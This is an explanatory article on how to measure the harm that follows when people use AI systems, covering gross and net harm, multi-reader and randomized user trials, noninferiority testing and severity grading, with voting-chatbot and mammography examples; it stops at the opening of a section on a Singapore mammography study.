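# Measuring the harm that follows when people use AI: multi-reader studies, user trials and trials in live use

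## From an AI's errors to harm among its users

An AI system's error rate is the share of test questions it gets wrong. The rate of harm among its users is a different quantity, because people decide how to act on its answers. Some people catch the AI's mistakes, some misread correct answers, and some would have gone wrong without the AI. To measure the harm rate, researchers have to study people working with the system. Much of the method comes from radiology. US regulations require makers of certain image-analysis software to show that it improves the performance of the clinicians who use it, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022).

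### A test of voting information

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a nonprofit had contractors put common voter questions, worded as in Google's autocomplete suggestions, to seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. According to Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact. The testers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

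This tested the AI alone, without voters. The testers put the question to each product themselves and graded the answers. Even the 5.9% is a share of answers, based on a grader's view of what such an answer might do, and doesn't measure how many voters missed a deadline.

Estimating the harm that an AI's errors cause among its users first requires knowing who asked it questions. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reported a mid-October survey of 5,273 US adults in which 8% had used a chatbot for information about the elections, most of them to ask about candidates or issues. The choice of chatbot also matters, since a voter who asked ChatGPT was about a third as likely to get a wrong answer as one who asked Claude. The testers may also have used a slightly different product from the one voters used. *AI chatbots are becoming political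 advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported Anthropic's objection that part of the test went through a developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had compared the developer interface with the product voters used and found similar results.

Other testers found different error rates. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University in which answers about eligibility and the time, place and manner of voting were accurate 92 to 95% of the time, with lower accuracy in Spanish. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated. CyberScoop reported that testers who retested two models in three states in 2026 found no errors, but that ChatGPT's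 lists of candidates in primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time. These tests differ in their questions, dates and treatment of omissions. A partial list can lead a voter to overlook a candidate even if everything on it is true. Refusals raise a similar difficulty. In the seven-product test, 32% of Spanish voting questions brought a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Whether failing to get an answer harms voters depends on where they turn next.

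### The steps from output to harm

For a wrong answer to hurt the person who asked, the AI has to err, the user has to miss the error and act on it (or fail to act because of it), and that action or inaction has to do damage. Often one of these steps doesn't happen. A voter who reads the wrong registration deadline may see the right one on a notice in the mail, or may already be registered. The direction of the error also matters, since a date later than the real deadline can keep someone from voting, while an earlier date seldom does. States United's *AI and Elections* gives a missed deadline, an incomplete application and a trip to the wrong polling location as examples of the damage.

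Harm can also follow when the AI is able to answer correctly. The user may misread the answer, disregard it, or never get it because they left out a fact it depends on, such as a recent move to another county.

Both routes fit into one formula for *gross harm*, the harm per use that occurs after people act, or fail to act, while using the AI:

**G = d × [ e × a + (1 − e) × m ]**

- **e** is the AI-alone error rate, the share of tasks that the AI gets wrong when it receives them in full.
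- **a** is the chance that the user acts wrongly on a task of that kind, usually by accepting the AI's error.
- **m** is the chance that the user acts wrongly on a task that the AI alone would have got right.
- **d** is the chance that a wrong action does damage.

The product e × a covers errors that the user accepts, and (1 − e) × m covers correct answers that the user misreads, ignores or never gets the AI to give. If one kind of mistake does more damage than the other, each product needs its own d. If the damage varies in size, d can be the average amount of damage instead of the chance of it.

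Testing the AI alone measures only one of the four numbers, e. This is a fair guide to harm when m is small, but m can be very large. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues found that language models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

An invented example shows how far harm can vary at a fixed error rate. Two groups of voters each ask 1,000 questions of a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time. Experienced voters know roughly how voting works, so they act on only 20% of the chatbot's errors, and they act wrongly on 2% of the questions it answers correctly. First-time voters act on 80% of the errors and act wrongly on 10% of the correctly answered questions. In both groups, half of all wrong actions cause the person to lose their vote.

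| Per 1,000 questions | Experienced voters | First-time voters |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the AI gets wrong | 100 | 100 |
| Errors the user accepts | 20 | 80 |
| Correct answers misread, disregarded or never elicited | 18 | 90 |
| Wrong actions in total | 38 | 170 |
| Votes lost | 19 | 85 |

First-time voters lose more than four times as many votes with the same chatbot, so anyone who applies a harm rate from one mix of users to another has to reweight it. If a developer halves the chatbot's error rate to 5%, lost votes among first-time voters fall by only a fifth, from 85 to about 68, because more than half of their wrong actions did not come from an AI error.

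### Net harm

Gross harm has no comparison in it. Some of those first-time voters would have lost their vote anyway, after a poor web search or a guess. *Net harm* subtracts what would have happened without the AI:

**Net harm = harm with the AI − harm without it**

Suppose that 25% of first-time voters would have acted wrongly without the chatbot, and that half of the wrong actions would again have led to a lost vote. They would then have lost 125 votes per 1,000 questions. With the chatbot they lose 85, so net harm is −40. The chatbot prevents more harm than it causes in this group, even though it errs one time in ten. If only 3% of experienced voters would have acted wrongly without the chatbot, they would have lost 15 votes per 1,000 questions. With it they lose 19, so net harm is +4. The chatbot therefore benefits only the first-time voters, even though their gross harm is much higher.

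The chatbot may have hurt some voters even if its net harm is −40. For example, it may have saved 70 votes and caused 30 people who would have voted without it to miss their chance. Comparing the two rates gives only the difference, because no one can observe the same voter facing the same deadline both with and without the chatbot.

Comparisons of this sort exist for political information, though they don't measure votes. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) measured people's beliefs about political issues before and after they researched some of the issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the government body where most of the team works, knowledge of the researched topics rose by almost exactly as much with either tool, even when the researchers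 prompted the chatbots to be more persuasive. Compared with a search engine, then, the chatbots did close to zero net harm to knowledge, whatever their error rate. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared the tools without users. Compared with ordinary search results, chatbots exposed a reader to false claims less often, and the AI summaries at the top of search pages did so more often. This is weaker evidence about harm because it compares error rates and leaves out what people do with the answers, but unlike the voting test, it compares AI with what people would otherwise use.

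### Scoring a judgement

Measuring either gross or net harm requires deciding which judgements were wrong, and radiology has established terms for this. A *reader* is a person who judges cases in a study, such as a radiologist reading scans. A *case* is one item to judge, such as one patient's images or one written scenario. The *reference standard* is the procedure that decides the right answer to a case, such as a biopsy for a suspected tumour or the election office's published rules for a voting question.

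Take a reader who judges 1,000 mammograms, 50 of which show a cancer according to the reference standard. The counts here are invented.

| | Cancer present | Cancer absent |
|---|---|---|
| Reader calls the case positive | 40 | 95 |
| Reader calls the case negative | 10 | 855 |
| Total | 50 | 950 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of actual positives that the reader calls positive, here 40 of 50, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of actual negatives that the reader calls negative, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Researchers report both because accuracy alone misleads when positives are rare. This reader is right in 895 of 1,000 cases, or 89.5%, while someone who called every scan negative would be right in 95% but miss every cancer.

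Sensitivity and specificity also depend on how suspicious a scan must look before the reader acts. A more cautious reader finds more cancers but raises more false alarms. To separate skill from caution, researchers ask readers to rate each case, for example from 0 to 100, and calculate sensitivity and specificity at every cut-off. Plotting sensitivity against one minus specificity gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the *AUC*, equals the chance that a random positive case gets a higher rating than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a reader rates three positive cases 90, 60 and 40, and four negative cases 50, 30, 20 and 10. The positive case has the higher rating in eleven of the twelve possible pairs (the exception is 40 against 50), so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 on average.

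The AUC measures how well a reader ranks cases. An AI could improve that ranking without changing any decision about which patients to recall, and patients are harmed through such decisions. For the primary analysis, the FDA recommends a summary of the ROC curve, with sensitivity and specificity alongside it. For those two measures, it wants the reader to make an explicit clinical decision, such as recall or no recall.

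### Three families of study, and the harms outside them

In a multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study, several readers judge many cases both aided (with the AI's output available) and unaided, and the analysis generalizes the result to other readers and cases. In a randomized user trial, researchers randomly assign people to do set tasks with or without the AI, and can compare the effect between novices and experts. In a prospective trial in live use, the AI is used on real cases as they arrive, and researchers follow what happens.

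The three kinds of study measure different stages between an AI's output and harm. An MRMC study usually ends at the reader's judgement. A user trial in which participants write their own questions also captures the answers they fail to elicit. Only studies in live use measure harm itself, but according to the FDA guidance, a field test for a very rare disease may need too many patients to be practical.

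In all of these designs, a person uses the AI and then makes a decision. But an agent, meaning an AI that carries out tasks by itself, may submit a form or delete a file while nobody is watching. The user's part of the formula then no longer applies, and the harm depends on how often the agent acts wrongly and whether anything downstream stops the damage. A study of users provides little information about either.

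Harm to third parties is easy to miss for another reason, which is that the user can get exactly what they wanted. If someone has a chatbot write a convincing fake notice about a polling place, the harm falls on voters who never used the chatbot, and they appear in the results only if the researchers decided beforehand to look for them. Sometimes there is no particular victim. Bode and Groome describe survey data in which election officials worry about how far AI-generated content might undermine public trust in elections, and a count of harm per use would not include that loss of trust.

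## Choosing the question, the comparison and the outcome

Before researchers pick a design, they need to write down the quantity they want to estimate, which statisticians call an *estimand*. One sentence is enough if it names the users, the tasks, the version of the AI, the comparison and the outcome. For the invented voting chatbot, it might read: "Among first-time voters in Ohio with a question about how to vote, how many more or fewer votes are lost per 1,000 questions when they have the March version of the chatbot than when they have a search engine?" Changing one part can change the answer. The chatbot's net harm was −40 for first-time voters but +4 for experienced voters.

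People who have an AI don't always use it, so a trial that gives some voters the chatbot measures the effect of access, which is smaller than the effect of use if many of them ignore it. The date of the trial also matters, because a trial run this month measures how well users do with an AI now, not how well they will do after a few years of practice. One of the 16 researchers interviewed for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), all of whom had run such trials or were running one, complained that people conflate the two. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) also recommends defining the target population separately from the sample, and stating where the findings should not be applied. The sample may be volunteers from an online panel, but developers usually want to know about other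 people.

### Choosing the comparison

Comparing people who have the AI's output with people who don't isolates its effect on their judgement. The FDA considers this comparison generally the most relevant for image-analysis software, since a radiologist without the software still has the scan and years of training. The comparison is artificial for a voter who needs a registration deadline, because hardly anyone without the AI would just guess the date.

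Giving the control group the tools people currently use shows what the AI changes in practice, which is net harm as defined above. But researchers have to specify those tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological dangers, warns that search engines increasingly include AI, so a control group with "basic internet access" may be getting AI help too. This is a particular problem in trials of whether AI helps people cause harm. A search engine with AI summaries is the right control for measuring the effect of removing one chatbot. If researchers want to measure the effect of AI as a whole, the control group needs a search engine without those summaries.

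If an AI is to take a colleague's place, the natural comparison is between one person with the AI and two people without it. In British breast screening, for example, two readers judge every mammogram, and one reader with an AI could do better than one reader alone but worse than two readers. Comparing a person using the AI with the AI alone shows whether the person adds anything. A developer deciding whether to release an update can compare it with the earlier version, but this doesn't show whether either version is better than no AI.

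The same results can make AI assistance look helpful or harmful, depending on the comparison. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. Using the AI therefore raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but they were still 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. When the same experimenters used bird photographs and an AI that was again 73% accurate, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so the combination beat both. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

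Their paper, in *Nature Human Behaviour*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It put the different scores on one scale using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64 on this scale, but scored 0.23 below the better of the two working alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI where the AI was better.

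Those experiments mostly predate chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search the literature on generative AI and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. It found the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever was better of people alone and the AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a measurement of the AI alone, so most of this research could not have revealed a shortfall.

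Both averages warrant caution. Results vary enormously between experiments, and smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when disappointing small studies go unpublished. The shortfall may also be somewhat exaggerated, because the better of two noisy scores tends to overstate true performance. Still, the 2026 analysis found much larger gains over people alone where the AI was better at the task than they were. As models improve, then, outperforming unaided people becomes an easy test for AI users to pass, even if they discard much of the AI's help.

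How people and AI combine their judgements also matters. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups containing both people and AI were more accurate than either alone because the two make different mistakes. By contrast, in over 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

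### Choosing the outcome

The possible outcomes form a ladder, from what someone believes to what finally happens to them or to others.

| Rung | Voting chatbot | Breast screening |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The voter knows the right deadline | A reader spots the cancer |
| Decision | The voter plans to register by then | Readers recall the woman for tests |
| Action | The voter sends the form in time | The woman attends and doctors treat the cancer |
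| Damage | Poll workers turn the voter away | The woman dies of a cancer that doctors could have cured |

Damage is the outcome that matters, but it is usually rare and often slow to appear, so most studies measure an earlier step. Two studies of the same Google mammography system show how much results can change from one step to the next. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran the system on the mammograms of 115,973 women. Alone, it flagged 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. (Both figures are low because they include cancers that surfaced up to 39 months later.) The researchers calculated that using the AI as the second reader would raise the number of cancers detected by 17.7 to 20.2%, depending on how a site handles disagreements.

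That calculation stopped before arbitration, the step in which readers settle whether to recall a woman. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, had 22 readers arbitrate in pairs, using past cases from two screening centres. After arbitration, one reader plus the AI found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women and two human readers found 7.6, not a significant difference. During arbitration, readers dismissed most of the interval cancers (those that cause symptoms between two screenings) that had been flagged. The AI and its human partner had flagged 32.4% of interval cancers, about twice as many as two humans did, but only 8.8% remained after arbitration, against 5.9% for two humans.

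The readers had some reason to overrule the AI, which had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 overruled cancers whose position was known. But anyone who had read only the accuracy results would have expected far more early diagnoses than the readers' decisions would have produced. Even this study could not show whether an earlier recall would have helped the women, because their actual care had taken place years before.

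Measuring an early outcome, such as errors, can also overstate harm, because many errors never lead to damage. Some harms appear only in later outcomes, such as surgery for a tumour that would never have caused trouble. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues add that AI can raise scores through fluent or lengthy writing without improving the skill the scores are meant to measure. Researchers who can measure only an early outcome therefore need separate evidence for each later step between that outcome and harm.

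### Grading how bad the harm is

Counting errors gives a forgotten follow-up call the same weight as a fatal overdose. *Severity weighting* scores each error by the harm it could do. Many medical studies use categories from the World Health Organization. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) applied a version with five categories: no harm, mild harm, moderate harm, severe harm and death. Severe harm means, roughly, that a patient needs a life-saving or other major intervention and faces a shorter life or lasting major damage.

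Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues graded AI advice this way in *First, do NOHARM* (2025, since revised with newer models). They took 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, and listed 4,249 things a doctor might do in response. Three physicians rated how much harm would follow from doing each one, if it was inappropriate, or from leaving it out, if it was needed. The researchers then compared the advice of 20 language models and 4 clinical AI tools with these ratings.

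Following the AI's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to mention a vital test. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than no care, but its advice could have caused severe harm more than eight times as often as the best system's.

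In the same project, 101 US physicians each wrote treatment plans for six cases. They scored higher with access to GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but lower than the leading models alone. They often left out good recommendations that the AI had given them. The results follow the same pattern as the two meta-analyses, this time on a score that reflects severity.

Wu and colleagues warn against reading their figures as rates of real clinical events, so the results do not mean that up to a quarter of patients would come to severe harm. Their automated grader often counted an action as omitted if the advice implied it without stating it, and no patient received the advice. On the ladder, these results are judgements about accuracy that include an estimate of possible harm.

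The weights given to errors can change which system appears safer. Wu and colleagues' overall score gave mild, moderate and severe errors 1, 8 and 24 points. Suppose that system A makes 40 mild errors per 100 cases, while system B makes 10 mild and 2 severe ones. A then appears safer, with 40 points to B's 58. If a severe error counted for 10 points, B would appear safer, with 30. Wu and colleagues chose their weights because the ranking of models stayed stable at nearby values. That is sensible for a leaderboard, but it is not evidence that one severe harm equals 24 mild ones. The safest practice is to fix the weights before seeing any results and to report the count in each category as well.

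An average also doesn't show how harm is distributed across cases. *Structural error asymmetry and harm-weighted analysis of ChatGPT versus ICU Physicians* compared ChatGPT's readings of patients' acid–base balance with those of intensive care physicians, and gave the highest harm weight to false reassurance about mixed disorders. The mean harm score was 0.184 for ChatGPT and 0.064 for the physicians, but the median was zero for both, and a minority of cases accounted for the whole difference.

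The people who assign these grades may be harsher or more lenient on a machine than on a colleague. In *blinded adjudication*, the experts who judge harm don't know whether the AI was involved. In a live trial, this can mean removing every mention of the AI from the patient's record before the experts see it. Wu and colleagues largely avoided the problem by having physicians rate possible actions instead of finished answers, so a rating could not depend on who had proposed the action. The physicians also did not see each other's ratings.

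The rule for settling disagreements between raters can matter as much as the blinding. Wu and colleagues called an error severe only if all three raters did. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* kept the more severe label when two raters differed. If three raters each have an independent 70% chance of calling a borderline action severe, all three will do so 34% of the time and at least one will 97% of the time. Two studies could therefore report very different rates of severe harm from the same advice.

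### Testing for improvement or for noninferiority

If the claim is that an AI helps, researchers test for improvement, as US regulations require for the image-analysis software described earlier. But sometimes the AI's benefit is something else, such as less work for people, and researchers test whether safety suffers. In Warren and colleagues' study, the AI cut the number of human screen readings by 46%. That would be welcome even if the AI found no extra cancers, provided it didn't miss many more.

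A finding of "no significant difference" in an ordinary test does not show that the AI is safe. Such a test is used to look for evidence against the assumption that the two groups do equally well. A small trial provides only weak evidence, so it is likely to find no significant difference even if the AI does harm. According to *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, a review of 88 medical reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or concluded equivalence found that 67% had claimed it after a test of this kind.

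A *noninferiority test* reverses the burden of proof. Researchers first fix a noninferiority margin M, the largest worsening they would still accept. They then start from the assumption that the AI is at least that much worse, and try to reject it:

**Assumption to reject: harm with the AI − harm without it ≥ M**

**Conclusion if they succeed: harm with the AI − harm without it < M**

In practice they calculate a confidence interval for the difference and check that its upper end is below M. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* describes the equivalent test for readers' performance. The invented trials below use a margin of one percentage point.

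| People per group | Harmed without AI | Harmed with AI | 95% interval for the difference, in points | Ordinary test | Noninferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.0% | 6.0% | −2.3 to +6.3 | No significant difference | Not shown |
| 10,000 | 4.0% | 4.2% | −0.35 to +0.75 | No significant difference | Yes |
| 40,000 | 4.0% | 4.4% | +0.12 to +0.68 | Significantly worse | Yes |

The smallest trial found no significant difference, but its results are compatible with the AI more than doubling the rate of harm. The largest trial showed that the AI does cause harm, but less than the margin allows. Whether that harm is acceptable depends entirely on how well the margin was chosen. A stricter threshold for significance is not always more cautious. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues recommend p < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, which guards against false claims of benefit. But an ordinary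 test for harm would miss more real harm at that threshold.

Converting a margin into numbers of people shows how much harm it would allow. Warren and colleagues set a margin that allowed the AI to lower sensitivity by up to 5 percentage points. With 723 cancers among the 45,602 women in their study, that would have permitted about 36 more missed cancers. The confidence interval for their result ruled out a loss of more than 0.7 points, or about 5 cancers.

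Noninferiority tests are easier to pass when a trial is badly run. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* warns against inferring noninferiority from an ordinary test that finds no significant difference, partly because the study may have been unable to detect a real one. The same problem can undermine a noninferiority test. Suppose that using an AI raises harm by 1.6 points, but half the people who receive it never open it. The difference between the groups shrinks to 0.8 points, and a large enough trial will show the AI to be noninferior at a margin of one point. Researchers therefore need to show that people used the AI and that the tasks were hard enough for harm to occur.

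Comparing each update only with the previous version can also let harm build up. With an allowed margin of one percentage point, five updates that each raise harm by 0.8 points can all pass, while harm rises from 4% to 8%. Comparing every version with the same baseline, such as people without the AI, prevents this.

The table matches common questions to the three families of design.

| Question | Comparison | Highest outcome usually measured | Design |
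|---|---|---|---|
| Do professionals judge cases better with the AI? | The same readers unaided | Decision | MRMC study |
| Can the AI replace one of two readers? | Two people | Decision, then damage | MRMC study, then a trial in live use |
| Do people choose better with a chatbot than with their usual tools? | People with a search engine or older AI | Decision | Randomized user trial |
| Does the person add anything to the AI? | AI alone on the same tasks | Decision | MRMC study or randomized user trial |
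| Is an update acceptably safe for users? | Earlier version, plus a fixed comparison | Decision or action | Randomized user trial testing noninferiority |
| Does introducing the AI prevent or cause damage? | Current practice | Damage | Prospective trial in live use |

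## Setting up a multi-reader multi-case study

Designers of an MRMC study can follow the FDA's 2022 guidance for most of the set-up. The guidance covers software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images, for example by circling a suspected tumour, so that a clinician can check them. It does not cover software that only offers a diagnosis or sorts patients by urgency. The guidance is not binding, though the underlying regulations are.

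The FDA first issued the document in 2012, and its website still listed the September 2022 version as final in July 2026. The agency's priorities for the next fiscal year include guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life and new advice on generative AI, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. In April 2026 the FDA refused to exempt certain radiology AI devices from review before sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

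### Readers and cases

Readers should resemble the people who will use the product. A panel of breast specialists from one university clinic shows how software helps such specialists, but the software may help a general radiologist in a small hospital quite differently. Panels are also often small. A 2014 review of 51 studies, *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, found a median of six readers, and 11 of the studies did not describe the readers' experience.

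Cases can come from archives or from new patients, but none should come from the data used to develop the AI. To avoid picking favourable cases, researchers can take every eligible case from each site in the order the patients arrived. But most of these cases will be negative. The two human readers in Warren and colleagues' screening study found 7.6 cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, a study would need about 33,000 mammograms to include 250 detected cancers, and a reader who spent one minute on each would need 550 hours to read them all once.

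Most researchers therefore use *enrichment*, which means putting more positive or difficult cases into a study than occur in practice. The FDA allows this, although it can change how readers behave. Adding positive cases also raises the share of positive calls that are correct. If 50 of 1,000 women have cancer, the earlier reader with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity makes 135 positive calls, of which 40, or 30%, are correct. If 500 of the 1,000 have cancer, 400 of 450 positive calls are correct, or 89%. To estimate how often a positive call is correct in practice, researchers have to recalculate this share with the real prevalence.

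A *stress test* adds cases that are harder than usual but still within the product's intended use, such as scans with small polyps for software that detects polyps of all sizes. It needs fewer cases to show a difference, but it will overstate the average benefit if the AI helps most with hard cases. The FDA advises against choosing cases according to how well the AI did on them. Leaving out the AI's worst failures would remove the cases in which it could mislead a reader.

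Developers who test one version after another on the same cases can end up tuning the AI to those cases, even without training on them directly. The FDA therefore prefers new cases for each new algorithm. If developers reuse cases, it recommends drawing them at random from a growing collection, limiting how often each one appears, recruiting new readers each time and letting the people who build the AI see only summary results.

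### The right answer and the scoring rule

Researchers should set the reference standard before anyone reads a case. For a patient who appears healthy, the standard is often a later examination. If researchers follow patients for only 12 months, they may classify a slow-growing cancer as healthy tissue and score a reader who spotted it as wrong. If they instead leave out every patient without a confirmed diagnosis, the remaining healthy patients would be an unusual group, because doctors order biopsies mainly for suspicious findings.

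When no test can establish the correct answer, experts have to decide it. The FDA recommends that these experts not also serve as readers, since they would be partly marking their own work. Researchers should report how many experts there were, what information they had and how they resolved disagreements. The experts should also work without seeing the output of the AI under study. Otherwise they may adopt some of its mistakes, and the study will count readers who repeat those mistakes as correct.

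A separate *scoring rule* determines whether a reader's response matches the reference standard. Suppose a woman has a tumour in her left breast, and a reader recalls her because of a harmless shadow in the right one. This is a correct detection if the rule only requires that she be recalled, but a missed cancer and a false alarm if the rule also requires the right location. A location rule must also specify details such as how far the reader's mark must overlap the tumour. Researchers should fix these details in advance, because a generous rule chosen afterwards can count misses as correct detections.

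### Training and ratings

Before the first session, readers learn what the AI is designed to detect, how to use it and how to record their answers. They practise on a mix of normal and abnormal cases from outside the test set, so that they don't already know the answer to any test case.

For each case, the reader first decides whether to recall the patient and then immediately gives a graded rating consistent with that decision. Gallas (2022), in *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis*, describes how the FDA did this in VIPER, its study of film and digital mammography, using a 202-point scale. Few clinicians normally rate patients this way, so Gallas advises giving them written instructions with reference points on the scale, and telling them that the aim is to rank cases, not to state true probabilities.

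Readers' ratings, which are used to calculate the AUC, can lead to a different conclusion from their decisions. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), six radiologists judged 258 lesions, half of them malignant. With the AI, the AUC rose from 0.921 to 0.953, a statistically significant increase. Sensitivity rose from 94.2% to 96.3% and specificity from 64.0% to 71.6%, but neither change was significant. The AI displayed a malignancy score, and readers may have moved their ratings towards it without changing their decisions. But a 7.6-point gain in specificity would matter if it were real, and six readers may have been too few to establish it.

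### Two reading orders

Researchers also have to decide when readers see the AI's output. In the *sequential* order, they see it straight after making their own judgement:

1. The reader judges a case without the AI and records a decision and a rating.
2. The AI's output appears.
3. The reader records a second decision and rating, then moves on to the next case.

This order suits a product that clinicians consult only after their own reading. Each reader makes both judgements within minutes of each other, so little else changes between them, and the study needs only one session.

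The main weakness of this design is that readers are looking at the case for a second time when they make the aided judgement. Some of the improvement may come from the extra time rather than from the AI. Readers may also put less effort into the first judgement, or hold back from calling a case positive, because they know that help is coming. To counter this, the FDA suggests withholding the AI's output for a random share of cases, and letting readers find out only after they have recorded their unaided answer.

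The *crossover* order uses separate sessions:

1. Researchers randomly divide the cases into halves A and B.
2. In session one, the reader judges half A unaided and half B with the AI.
3. The reader waits at least four weeks.
4. In session two, the reader judges half A with the AI and half B unaided.

This suits a product whose output is on screen from the start. *AI-Based Myocardial Segmentation and Attenuation Mapping Improved Detection of Myocardial Ischemia*, a study of emergency heart scans, put one junior, one experienced and one expert reader in each of two groups and divided 119 cases into two sets. In the first session, each group had the AI's coloured maps for a different set, and in the second, each had the maps for the other set. The six readers made 1,428 readings in total.

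Swapping matters because readers' performance can change between sessions. In this invented example, the AI raises a reader's sensitivity by 4 points, and practice raises it by 3 points in the second session.

| | Session one | Session two |
|---|---|---|
| Half A | Unaided: 60% | With AI: 67% |
| Half B | With AI: 64% | Unaided: 63% |

Average sensitivity is 65.5% with the AI and 61.5% without it, so the study correctly finds a gain of 4 points. If the reader had judged every case unaided first and with the AI second, sensitivity would have risen from 60% to 67%, and the improvement from practice would have been wrongly attributed to the AI.

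The interval between sessions, called the *washout*, is meant to let readers forget the cases. The FDA recommends at least four weeks and asks for supporting data if researchers choose a different interval. Many studies use less. Kwon and colleagues waited two weeks, the heart study's washout was at least two weeks, and the shortest in VIPER was 27 days, though the median was 50. Swapping doesn't fully protect against a short washout, because a reader who remembers where the AI put its mark in session one is no longer unaided in session two. This makes the AI's benefit look smaller than it is. Crossover results are also noisier than sequential ones, since a reader's judgment of the same case can vary from day to day.

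### Fully crossed and split-plot layouts

In a *fully crossed design*, every reader judges every case under every condition. With 20 readers, 400 cases and two conditions, that makes 16,000 readings, or 800 per reader. This design gets the most information from a fixed set of cases, so it makes sense when cases are scarce.

In a *split-plot design*, researchers divide readers and cases into groups, and each group of readers judges only its own cases. Each reader still judges the same cases with and without the AI, so differences in difficulty between the groups' cases largely cancel out of the comparison. With four groups of five readers, and 100 of the 400 cases for each group, each reader does 200 readings and the study needs 4,000 in total.

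Cutting the readings by three quarters loses less information than it seems to, because readers tend to struggle with the same cases, and a twentieth opinion on a scan adds little to the first five. In one part of VIPER, each of 20 readers judged 154 of the 308 cancer-free cases. According to Gallas, the standard error of specificity (the typical size of the chance error) was 0.040, and would have been 0.039 if every reader had judged all 308. Researchers can split a study only so far. As rules of thumb, Gallas suggests at least 20 positive and 20 negative cases per reader, and at least three readers per case.

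*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* also uses the term "split-plot" for a second layout, in which all the cases appear under both conditions but each reader works under only one. Differences in skill between the two sets of readers then add to the noise, so such a study needs more readers or more cases. Anyone reading about a split-plot study should check which layout it used.

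The order of cases needs planning in any layout, since readers tire over a session. One approach the FDA mentions is the *Latin square*, a grid in which each symbol appears once in every row and once in every column. The schedule below is for the first session of a crossover study with four readers and 100 cases, divided at random into four blocks of 25 (A to D).

| | Read first | Read second | Read third | Read fourth |
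|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | A with AI | B unaided | D unaided | C with AI |
| Reader 2 | B with AI | C unaided | A unaided | D with AI |
| Reader 3 | C unaided | D with AI | B with AI | A unaided |
| Reader 4 | D unaided | A with AI | C with AI | B unaided |

Each block comes first for one reader, second for another, and so on, so that readers aren't always tired when they reach a particular block. Each block also follows every other block once. For each block, two readers use the AI and two don't, and the same is true of each position in the session. At least four weeks later, the readers repeat the schedule, this time using the AI only for the blocks they first read unaided, with the cases shuffled within each block. After this second round, all four readers have judged all 100 cases both with and without the AI, for a total of 800 readings. A larger study can assign several readers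 to each row.

### The Singapore mammography study

*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI called FxMammo helps radiologists find breast cancer, and whether it helps less experienced ones more. The 17 readers were nine junior residents, four senior residents and four consultants, all working at the National University Hospital in Singapore. None had read mammograms with AI before.

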